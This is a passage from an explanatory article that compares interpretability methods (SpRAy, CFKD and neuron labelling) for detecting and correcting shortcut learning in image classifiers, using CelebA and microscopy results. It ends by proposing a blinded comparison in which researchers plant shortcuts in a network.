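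In some of these failures, SpRAy found patterns that Delzer and Bender hadn't planned. On the CelebA images, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. On microscope images of tissue, it picked out a few with a black bar across them, all from the same class. Both patterns may be real shortcuts that arose by chance, although the study didn't test whether they affected the predictions. So a method that never names a neuron can also find patterns nobody was looking for.

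Correcting a shortcut doesn't require naming a neuron either. CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. On the two CelebA datasets with gender as the shortcut, it raised worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 52.1% on one and from 40.6% to 67.9% on the other. These gains are larger than the one Vitry and colleagues achieved on CelebA, but the networks and training images differed. CFKD also retrained the network and relied heavily on a teacher network, which was trained on unbiased data and stood in for a human expert.

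This evidence doesn't show that neuron labels find more shortcuts than the alternatives. The labels do add a description that a person can check and a specific part of the network to examine. To settle the question, researchers could plant several kinds of shortcut in a network and give it to people who don't know what the shortcuts are. The researchers could then compare the methods by the number of shortcuts found, false alarms raised and hours of human work needed.
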